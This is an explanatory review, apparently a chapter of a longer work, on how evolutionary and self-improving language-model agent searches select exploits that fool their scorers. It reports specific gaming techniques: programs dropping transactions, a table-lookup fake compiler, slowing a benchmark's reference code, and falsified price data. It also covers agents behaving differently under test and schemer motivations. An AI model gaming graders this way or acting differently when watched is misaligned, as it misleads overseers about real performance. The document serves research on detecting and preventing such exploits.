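Removing the archive comes close to switching selection off, which Gurkan and colleagues did with their chains of edits. Here the agents did much worse without the archive, so a capable source of variation wasn't enough. But the zeros exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. A better baseline for the 0.710 is an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.630.

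To test the editor separately, the researchers used editors that had evolved on these two tasks to improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. In 50 iterations, the original editor produced a median gain of zero, while the evolved editors produced a gain of 0.620 from the same starting agent. The search had made useful edits more likely. It could also make exploits more likely if the editor learned from past scores that included them.

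Some of the evolved editors kept notes on which versions had scored well and why. Such notes can also help an agent correct a bad strategy. One agent was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After an automated check flagged the imbalance, its accuracy rose to 63%.

The main experiments kept the scoring and the choice of parents outside the agents' control. Hiding the final test prevents agents from learning its answers, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". In a smaller experiment, they let the newest agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents. An agent with that power could make itself the next parent whatever its score. The rules the researchers describe instead combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few offspring. These rules did slightly better than random choice and slightly worse than the hand-written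 rule, but neither difference was statistically significant.

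## Measured exploit rates in language-model search

Few of the accounts so far include how many candidates did not use exploits, because hardly anyone went back to check. In 2026, several teams checked by logging whole searches, retesting the winning programs under stricter rules, and in one case giving the same model the same tasks without evolution.

### A fivefold gain that disappeared

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined the logs of 600 searches. They had run three search methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 candidate programs per run. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. GPT-5 mini, a small model, wrote all the programs.

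In one task, a program has to order 300 database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored about five times as high as the best of 8,000 programs that the model had written independently, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same runs, explains the loophole. The transactions come in three batches of 100. The scorer checks that a program returns a valid ordering of the transactions in its list, but not that the list contains all 100. A list with a single transaction passes and finishes very quickly. The score is a million divided by one plus the finishing time, so a program scores higher by dropping any transaction that delays the finish. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one batch and completed the other two.

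The researchers then re-ran the winning programs and counted the transactions. When they allowed only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's best score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of the independent programs. They also checked the other tasks.

| Task | Flawed programs that the scorer accepted | Runs that ended with one |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
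| Cloudcast (sending data to many places cheaply) | Plans that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misreported their price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language-model servers) | Schedulers that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | None | 0 of 120 |

The last two scorers validate each program's output themselves. The Cloudcast scorer calculates a plan's price from network data that the plan supplies, much as AlphaEvolve's false-length list supplied its own length. One plan with false data scored highest across all EvoX runs on that task.

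These counts give a rough estimate of u, the chance that a candidate contains an exploit. If about 1 candidate in 1,000 contained the PRISM exploit, 18% of runs with 200 candidates would find it, which matches the observed 22 runs in 120. For transaction scheduling, the estimate is about 1 in 8,000. Both estimates assume that candidates are independent, and both leave out any exploit that a run found and then lost. They are well below the 1 in 200 in the earlier worked example and roughly in the same range as the rate for GenProg's random edits. On some tasks, a model that can read the task description evidently doesn't write exploits at a high rate.

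### When the exploit appeared and how it spread

Neither paper lists the iteration at which each exploit appeared. Oved and colleagues say only that AdaEvolve found the transaction exploit "early and cheaply", but the companion paper contains enough information to narrow this down. For each budget, Oved and colleagues calculated the best way to divide it between more runs and longer runs. With about 800 AdaEvolve programs for transaction scheduling, the best choice was 19 runs of 40 iterations. Forty runs of 20 iterations would have used about as many programs and would have been certain to include both of the runs that found the extreme exploit, so that split would have been better if either run had found it by iteration 20. With the full budget, running past 40 iterations gave no further gain. The exploit therefore probably appeared between iterations 20 and 40, after a few dozen candidates.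 The other 38 AdaEvolve runs went through 200 candidates each without ending on it.

None of the 8,000 independent programs appears to have used this extreme form, since the best of them scored about 4,200, against 21,277 for AdaEvolve's winner. This is weak evidence that the exploit needed inheritance, because AdaEvolve found it only twice in about 7,700 tries, and at that rate 8,000 independent programs would contain no examples about 12% of the time. A search could also have reached it gradually, since dropping some of the transactions already raises the score. OpenEvolve's program, which omits 45 transactions, could be an intermediate stage. The ancestors of AdaEvolve's two winners would show whether the final version arrived in a single edit.

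Selection multiplied the exploit once it appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all shared it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Counting candidates in that run would give an exploit rate above 33%, although the search may have discovered the exploit only once. The rate per run, 3 in 120, is a better guide to how often a search discovers an exploit.

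Two exploit runs also distorted the comparison between methods. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run on this task, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploit runs scored 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three. The usual practice of keeping the best of several runs makes choosing an exploit more likely. If each run has a 5% chance of producing an exploit, someone who runs AdaEvolve 40 times and keeps the highest-scoring program has an 87% chance of choosing one.

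### Evolution against independent sampling

The 8,000 independent programs are an example of one-shot filtering, since the model wrote each one from the task description alone. Researchers usually give one-shot filtering and evolutionary search equal numbers of programs. However, an evolutionary prompt also contains the parent program and part of the archive, and both grow during the search. Oved and colleagues found that producing an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. The tokens used for one evolved program could produce nearly six independent ones.

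At equal token cost, and with the exploits removed, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In one of those 12, sampling was about 1% ahead, which is within the margin of error. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three methods. The last two columns come from repeats with other models.

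| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | — |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | — |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | — | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | — | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | — | 1.06–1.15 |

The Heilbronn problem asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think inheritance helps there because a program can keep improving through many small edits. On the other tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a program nearly as good from scratch. An exploit that fits into one draft should therefore not need inheritance, as with the patches that random search found in program repair, but inheritance should help with an exploit that takes several rewarded steps. These ratios don't test that prediction because they compare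 scores earned without exploits.

The Gemini results also show that the task alone doesn't determine how much inheritance helps. On Cloudcast, evolution added almost nothing to GPT-5 mini's best score but more than 50% to Gemini's. The researchers found the transaction exploit in none of the 118 winning programs they checked from the Gemini runs. It appeared in only 3 of 120 GPT-5 mini runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Evolution also changes more than inheritance, because its prompts show the model earlier programs. A cleaner test would show the model the same programs in both conditions and switch off only the rule that selects them.

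The comparison favors sampling because it stops when the independent programs run out. Generating all 8,000 of them took between 28 and 48 million tokens, depending on the task. A set of 40 evolutionary runs took 194 million tokens on average, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary search. By that point, sampling had leveled off, and the last doubling of the sample had raised the best score by between 0% and 3.6%. The evolutionary runs were still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds.

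When each side had the same number of programs, evolution used about six times as many tokens, but its average lead was only 9%, compared with 7% when the two sides had equal budgets. Extending the equal-budget comparison to evolution's full budget couldn't have raised the average lead above 9%, because adding independent programs can't lower their best score.

### Gains that vanish outside the test

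Counting transactions catches a program that skips the work, but it would miss one that does the work only under test conditions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the company Weco AI, uses a broader measure. An agent edits code for 100 steps to raise a public score, and the researchers then apply a private test that the agent never sees. They call the result reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not.

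*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, gives the full methods in an appendix. The agents worked on 43 tasks from KernelBench, where the aim is to speed up a graphics-processor kernel. The public score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with that kernel installed. A kernel that failed the private test altogether also counted as a hack. The agents also worked on 10 scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench, where the public score used some of the test cases and the private score used all of them. Three models each ran five versions of the agent three times per task, for a total of 2,385 searches.

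By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results counted as reward hacking. With the basic agent, the three models' rates on KernelBench ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The abstract also reports that the percentage of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The body of the paper describes the same numbers as the gap between the share of KernelBench tasks with a public gain and the share with a real one. That gap need not equal the share of tasks that were hacked. For example, if 90% of tasks improve on the public test and 32% on the private one, the gap is 58 points. But if 5% of tasks improve only on the private test, then 63% improve only on the public one, and those are the hacks. Neither reading explains why the figure at 100 steps is so far below the headline figure of 73.8%, which also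 came from 100-step searches.

A rise of this kind would not by itself show that gains from longer searches are more likely to be false. After 10 steps, an agent may not have made the kernel any faster, and a task with no public gain can't count as reward hacking. As more tasks show a public gain, the percentage counted as reward hacking rises even if the same proportion of those gains is false. Reporting the share of public gains that failed the private test at each step would separate the two effects.

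### Exploits or ordinary overfitting?

The definition also covers results that few people would call exploits. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast. Training then speeds up by only about 1%, and if a small timing error hid that gain, the kernel would count as a hack. The researchers mention real tricks, such as disabling the gradient calculations that training needs, or writing a kernel that works for only a few input sizes, but they don't say what share of the 73.8% came from such tricks.

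On ALE-Bench, the paper says that reward hacking corresponds to overfitting, which means fitting the particular public cases instead of the general problem. A search can favor candidates that happen to suit those cases, just as the search for probe designs favored lucky training runs. The rates are also uncertain because the benchmark run covered only 10 problems. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 43.3%, plus or minus 19.3 points.

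*SpecBench* gives a better idea of how common deliberate exploits are. Its 30 tasks, such as writing a database or a C compiler, have visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues classified the agents' programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, a program handled each feature separately but failed when the features had to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

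Exploits were rare but could still be selected. On the compiler task, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The filter chose it over a real compiler of 7,900 lines that the agent had written earlier in the same search, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

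A gap between visible and hidden scores can also come from a missing test. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that had been developed against a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which it accepted when it should have rejected them. The tests its developers used contained only valid programs. The 73.8% for kernels is therefore best read as the share of results whose gains failed to carry over. The share with exploits is probably smaller, by an unknown amount.

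### Agents selected on hidden scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used private scores for selection as well as for measurement. Their system, AIDE², evolves agents that do AI research tasks. Each agent improves code using a public score and submits one solution per task, which a private test then scores. A second agent, which can see these private scores, then rewrites the best agent so far. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

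The researchers tested the resulting agents on kernels, which had played no part in selection. They used 38 pairs, each with a kernel and a type of model to train with it. This time, a result counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but then either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% (21 of 38) |
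| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% (15 of 38) |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% (12 of 38) |
| Agent built by Weco's engineers | 39% (15 of 38) |

These figures aren't comparable with the 73.8%, because the definition and the model were different and each search had only 20 steps. If the pairs were independent, a fall as large as the one from 21 pairs to 12 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but pairs that share a kernel probably aren't independent, so the evidence for a real fall is probably weaker than that. The percentages include pairs in which the agent failed to speed up the kernel, so an agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speedups. All the evolved agents in the table come from one lineage. Srikanth and colleagues completed two more runs, which accepted two and four rewrites, but they don't give reward-hacking rates for those.

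They also don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction to write solutions that generalize, with a reminder that a private test will decide the score. The final agent adds it to every prompt for writing code. It could reduce overfitting directly, and selection on private scores would favor it. A simple check would be to remove it from the final agent and repeat the 38 tests. Another candidate, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose.

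In one version of the search in *Harmony Harness* (2026), the private and public sides were not separate. A language model rewrote the code around a coding agent while reading the grader's raw error messages, and the search kept any rewrite that passed at least as many functional tests as before. On the 30 tasks used in the search, the combined score for working, secure code rose from the original agent's 46.7 to 100, but the security gain did not carry over to other tasks. The difference between the two systems is consistent with the idea that hidden scores help, but the systems differ in too many other ways to prove it.

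AIDE²'s final agent also repaired a broken scorer. On one task, the private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, so every other case failed too. The agent's code included a patch that confined the failure to the one case. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the search repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But a crash would have lowered the agent's score, so a filter could have kept the repair for the same reason it keeps an exploit. The patch also suggests that the agent's code could affect the private scoring, which is the access an agent would need to tamper with it.

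### Re-running programs and reading their code

A hidden test that has the same flaw as the public one doesn't expose the exploit. Catching the program that scheduled one transaction per batch took a different kind of test, which counted the transactions.

That test required re-running only about 6 programs per run instead of 200, because Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far. They point out that storing one coverage figure with each score would have made this unnecessary. Re-running programs afterward has two drawbacks. The search may already have spent a third of its effort on variations of an exploit. Re-running can also miss exploits. The Cloudcast plans with false prices got the same false prices again, and the researchers found them only by comparing each plan's network data with the real network.

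In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) removed exploits during the search. Their system, Vesper, uses a second agent to read the code of each scored program and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. A program that this agent flags as an exploit can't become a parent. They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii and the best known result is about 2.636.

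When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of them, or 16.6% if the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. The inspector could have missed some, but in the searches without inspection, the stronger model's searches recorded impossible scores of more than 10 billion, while the weaker model's scores all stayed within the possible range. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection becomes more necessary as models improve. That is a reasonable suspicion, but two models, one problem and two runs of each version are not enough to establish a trend.

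They also say that inspection improved the stronger model's search, but their results don't show this. The best valid score was 2.63599 without inspection and either 2.63599 or 2.63110 with it. The searches may have been too close to the best known result for a difference to appear. Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the winners of 120 runs on what appears to be the same problem. Their scorer validated the circles, and their model only submitted programs, while Vesper's agents worked in a folder that also contained the evaluation code.

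Asking an agent to inspect its own work was less reliable. In the Weco study, some versions of the agent paused to review their history for signs of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues report that the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench was 78.5% without reviews, and 81.6%, 61.5% and 79.9% when each step had a 10%, 15% and 20% chance of triggering one. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so the drop at 15% may be partly luck. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

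### Patching the scorer, again and again

A researcher can also fix the scorer each time an exploit turns up, but the next exploit may use a different flaw. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a case with OpenEvolve. The programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed limit. The scorer didn't check how many parts a program kept, and evolution exploited the omission. After the researchers added the check, another exploit appeared at iteration 1,264 of a search, this time in code that was supposed to be off limits. OpenEvolve marks the editable code with comments, but its default prompt doesn't mention these markers, and OpenEvolve doesn't enforce them when a model submits edits.

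*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to repair exploitable scorers. One language-model agent tries to pass a test without doing the task, and a second patches the scorer to block whatever worked. A third agent then attempts the task honestly, and the patch stays only if this attempt passes. The cycle repeats for up to 10 rounds, plus rounds in which the agents share patches between tasks. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by using one known correct solution instead of the third agent.

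They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the patched scorers, with and without hints from published exploits. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

| Benchmark and type of attempt | Original scorer | Patched scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions | 98% | 0%; 98% after a further repair |
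| Terminal Bench: attacks with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The first version of the patched KernelBench scorer stopped every attack by rejecting every submission, including honest solutions. The known correct solution had never used the standard PyTorch method for submitting custom kernels, so nobody noticed when a patch blocked that method. The researchers had a model relax the strictest patches, and honest solutions passed again. When they repaired the scorers from earlier rounds in the same way, attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time after round 2, 61% after round 5 and never from round 8 on.

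These attackers had instructions to cheat, so their success rates measure how vulnerable a scorer is, not how often an ordinary search would exploit it. They also provide some evidence on whether being able to read the scorer matters. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the new kernel. On two occasions, attackers who could read the scoring code found a way to slow the reference program down, and one reported a speedup of 93,862 times. No attacker found the trick in 49 attempts without the code, though that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%.

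Terminal Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, was harder to protect, partly because its tasks have less in common. Its patches also rejected more honest solutions. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, a patch compared the program's gradients with a reference, which blocked fake results but also rejected correct programs that used a slightly different formula. Patching can't fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the scorer can't access the underlying disk, so it can't determine whether the agent overwrote the file or only deleted it.

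## What the cases imply for AI agents selected by results

A company with many AI agents can end up running something close to an evolutionary search. It looks at which agents got the best results and gives new agents their prompts, saved notes or code. Suppose that customer-service agents keep notes on what has worked, and that every Monday each new agent gets the notes of one of last week's most productive agents. One agent has written, "Mark a request as solved if the customer hasn't replied within an hour." The argument that this exploit will spread has five premises:

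1. The agents vary in ways that affect their results.
2. New agents inherit some of that variation.
3. The company tries many variants.
4. An exploit is within reach, so ordinary variation can produce it.
5. The filter can't tell the exploit from success.

If all five are true, the exploit will probably appear, but it will spread only if it also scores better than honest work. An exploit that only matches the score of honest work gains no advantage from selection. The note about silent customers scores better because it closes requests that honest agents leave open.

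The conclusion of this argument is that selection finds exploits. People also cite digital evolution as evidence that selection produces behavior that changes during tests, and that it produces agents that plan to deceive. Those two claims are stronger, and both need premises that are not on the list.

Digital evolution shows that the argument that blind selection finds exploits works when its premises are true. It also shows that a blind search can find exploits in some scorers, such as GenProg's test scripts, but not in others. But the experimenters built variation and inheritance into their systems and ran many trials. Whether a company's AI agents meet these conditions depends on how the company runs them.

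### What agents inherit

Copies of one language model can come to differ, as the first premise requires. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times and let it set its own reward for each answer. Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but all 60 resulting models were somewhat different. Some wrote that they had human-like feelings, and one praised its own answer as a "full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the training changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas saving notes does not. Agents with identical weights can still diverge if their notes record different experiences.

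The second premise doesn't hold for an agent that starts every task with the same prompt and no memory, because an exploit it finds on one task doesn't carry over to the next. Prompts and code do carry over, and a computer copies them exactly. Notes are less reliable, but through a shared memory they can influence agents that aren't descended from the one that wrote them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes such a memory, which every copy of an AI can read and write.

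The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows how much unreliable copying matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for the training of language models, but it applies to any population:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

Here s is how much of some trait an individual has, and T is the average of s. w is the individual's number of copies relative to the average, and Δs is how much the trait changes in copying. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission.

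Suppose 10% of the customer-service agents have the note about silent customers, and the company copies their notes 1.5 times as often as the average agent's. The selection term is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the share rises from 10% to 15% in a week. If agents summarize their notes before passing them on, and a fifth of the summaries omit this one, the transmission term is −0.03 and the share rises only to 12%. If a third omit it, the share stays at 10%. A summary can also turn a legitimate note into an exploit, for example by dropping the words "after calling the customer twice."

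### Whether agents get enough trials

Working agents get far fewer trials than Avida's organisms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the number of generations matters, not the time they take, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a billion generations would last two and a half seconds each, and a million would last 42 minutes each. Forty-two minutes is enough to test an agent on many coding tasks but not to find out whether a sales agent's customers come back, so selection at that pace couldn't take repeat business into account.

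The number of trials needed to find an exploit depends on u, the chance that a new variant contains it. A company that starts 200 agents a week, each with different notes, tries about 10,000 variants a year. If u is 1 in 100,000, the exploit has roughly a 10% chance of appearing within the year. If u is 1 in 1,000, the average wait is five weeks. A u of about 1 in 1,000 would explain the most common exploit in the OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve logs. So the objection holds for rare exploits, but language models may not need to look for rare ones.

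Another objection is that a language model can propose exploits without any selection. Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not removed the old failures and can even "supercharge" them. If a model writes an exploit in one draft out of 200, we can explain the exploit without evolution. But selection still affects how often people encounter it. Someone who uses the unfiltered model encounters it in 0.5% of tasks, while someone who uses only the drafts that pass a strict filter may encounter it in nearly all of them.

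Selection also can't amplify behavior that never occurs. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in none of the 8,192 possible prompt-response pairs could not become more or less common, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think this explains why many current models probably finish training without some exploits that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them. A model might also learn early to avoid a crude exploit because it got caught, and then never try a subtle version that would have worked. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, uses a simulation to examine how a model's starting traits affect what training amplifies, including a "rich-get-richer" effect. Two companies using the same filter could therefore get different results if they start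 with different models.

### Tests that reward real competence

The fifth premise is about the filter, so designers can try to make it false. A good filter would select for competence as reliably as a bad one selects for exploits. Hidden scores seem to have helped in AIDE², the search that evolved research agents.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a filter that improved. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models to find hidden behaviors. Their first reward measured how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Their second was a yes-or-no reward on models with a behavior planted in their instructions, and the auditor learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which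 was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor would raise too many false alarms. The final auditor scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Without harmless cases, an auditor could report a hidden behavior in every model and never be wrong to do so. If half the models are harmless, this exploit gives the wrong answer half the time.

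Penalizing detected cheating is less dependable. If an agent can cheat in two ways and a monitor recognizes only one, the penalty can leave the other as the option with the highest reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative called GRAFT. When the monitor detects cheating, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed. It would not remove exploits that agents pass on as notes or code, because those are stored outside the weights.

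### When competition is the filter

Hendrycks worries about a selection process that nobody designs, in which companies and armed forces adopt whichever AI agents do best against rivals and copy successful designs. Natural selection needs variation, retention of traits and differences in fitness, and Hendrycks expects AI development to have all three. In his account, this would produce agents that deceive people and seek power, even if some developers make theirs safe.

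As one step in this argument, Hendrycks compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the second to do better in general because it has more options. This assumes that the second agent can judge when it is likely to get caught. A high enough fine should also make crime a losing strategy.

A filter can still favor a losing strategy if it selects individual winners over a short period. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $10,000 each time, with a 2% chance of a $1 million fine. Each violation then loses $10,000 on average. But about two thirds of the agents that break the rule 20 times are never fined, and each of those earns $200,000 more than an agent that obeyed it. A company that copies its top earners will mostly copy rule-breakers. It could avoid this by comparing the average result of all the agents that break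 the rule with the average of those that don't.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. By that standard, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand, even if it intends nothing. Tierra's parasites are a fair comparison in this respect, since they also spread without intentions.

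The experiment on robots with blue lights supports only part of the argument. The robots evolved misleading signals when unrelated robots competed as individuals, and useful ones when the robots were identical or whole colonies competed. Selection for results can therefore produce cooperation, and a company could choose to judge teams instead of single agents. Hendrycks would answer that the agents have to cooperate with people. The robots helped members of their own colonies, and a team of identical agents could likewise cooperate on an exploit at its customers' expense. The experiment included no equivalent of customers, so we can't infer from it how often that would happen.

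### Behavior that depends on the test

In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) connects Ofria's Avida organisms, which seemed to play dead during a test, with an older worry about advanced AI, the "treacherous turn". In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while people monitor it and pursues its own, hostile objectives once they stop. Muehlhauser presents the Avida case as a sign that this can happen in a system far less intelligent than a superintelligence.

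The organisms behaved differently in the test and misled the experimenter, but they had no objectives to hide. They made a treacherous turn only if the behavioral half of the definition is enough.

Selection produces behavior of this kind only if two more premises are true. The agent must be able to detect some difference between the test and normal use. Two filters must also favor opposite behavior, because a single filter would not favor different behavior in different places. Ofria's experiment had both, because the test deleted fast organisms while the main environment rewarded them.

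A company can easily create the same arrangement. Suppose a safety test, run in a folder called "sandbox", rejects agents that delete files without asking, while the weekly ranking rewards speed. An agent with the note "always ask" passes the test but ranks below one with the note "ask if the folder is called sandbox", which also passes and works faster everywhere else. The second note could have an innocent origin, such as a complaint about a deletion in a folder with that name, and the agent using it would still pass the test and rank higher.

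Language models can recognize some tests, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on behavior. This alone doesn't show that selection caused the awareness, because language models have also read a great deal about how people test AI systems. Giving a model the same tests before and after a period of selection would help separate the two possible causes, provided researchers also tested a comparison model trained for just as long with random rewards.

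### Why traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning is also a filter, since it makes responses that earn high rewards more likely. Soubki and colleagues treat each response as an individual and divide its probability after a training step by its probability before. A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait.

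The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90%. After 100 training steps, or 12,800 answers, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The Price equation closely tracked the change.

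On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, while one that follows a user's suggestions, half of which are correct, is right 50% of the time. Deferring to the user was therefore a quick way for a model that was bad at arithmetic to improve. Nobody rewarded deference itself, and the model could develop it without planning to flatter anyone.

A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. It isn't a necessary result of training, since a model could in principle memorize a good response for every situation. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model of how it might win out anyway. Let p be the chance that the AI reasons about reward on a given attempt, A the average reward when it does, and B the average reward when it uses skills specific to the task.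 The expected reward is

R = pA + (1 − p)B

Training increases p as long as A is larger than B. If p starts at 1%, however, the other 99% of attempts give the AI practice in task-specific skills, and B may catch up with A before p has risen much. The number of different training tasks can determine whether this happens. The post assumes that the habit of thinking about reward carries over from one task to another, while task-specific skills mostly don't, so each additional task speeds up the growth of p everywhere but does little for B. Beyond a certain number of tasks, reward-seeking takes over, and that number is higher if p starts lower. According to the post, several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two kinds.

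Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test mostly qualitative arguments. The researchers checked it on several training setups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

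Varied tests may not reliably select for competence. They reduce the value of any single exploit, because a trick that works on one scorer fails on the next, but they increase the value of a general ability to work out what each scorer rewards. An agent with that ability might serve people well where scorers reward the right things, and exploit the scorers that don't.

The experimental evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more often with their grader when they believed its criteria conflicted with what their users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two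 models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

### Agents that plan to deceive

Evolved programs like Ofria's organisms have no model of their overseer, so they are not evidence that selection produces planned deception. But language-model agents were trained on many descriptions of tests, inspectors and liars, and many of these agents can predict how a person will react to a report. Evidence for or against planned deception therefore has to come from studying language-model agents.

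Mallen and Shlegeris offer the most detailed account of how selection might bear on the question. They expect an AI to end up with patterns of thought that lead to behavior that gets those same patterns selected. Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something that being selected makes possible. It might want to make as many paperclips as it can in the long run, and score well so that people will deploy it.
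- A kludge is a collection of narrower habits that together happen to earn full reward.

A kludge could consist entirely of conditional rules like those of the evolved robots, whereas a schemer has to plan around its overseers to pursue a long-term goal.

If all three earn the same reward, selection by results can't favor one over another. The outcome then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything besides the score that makes one motivation more likely than another. Very many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely, but narrow habits need less reasoning, which favors kludges. One commenter on the post objects that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of how neural networks learn.

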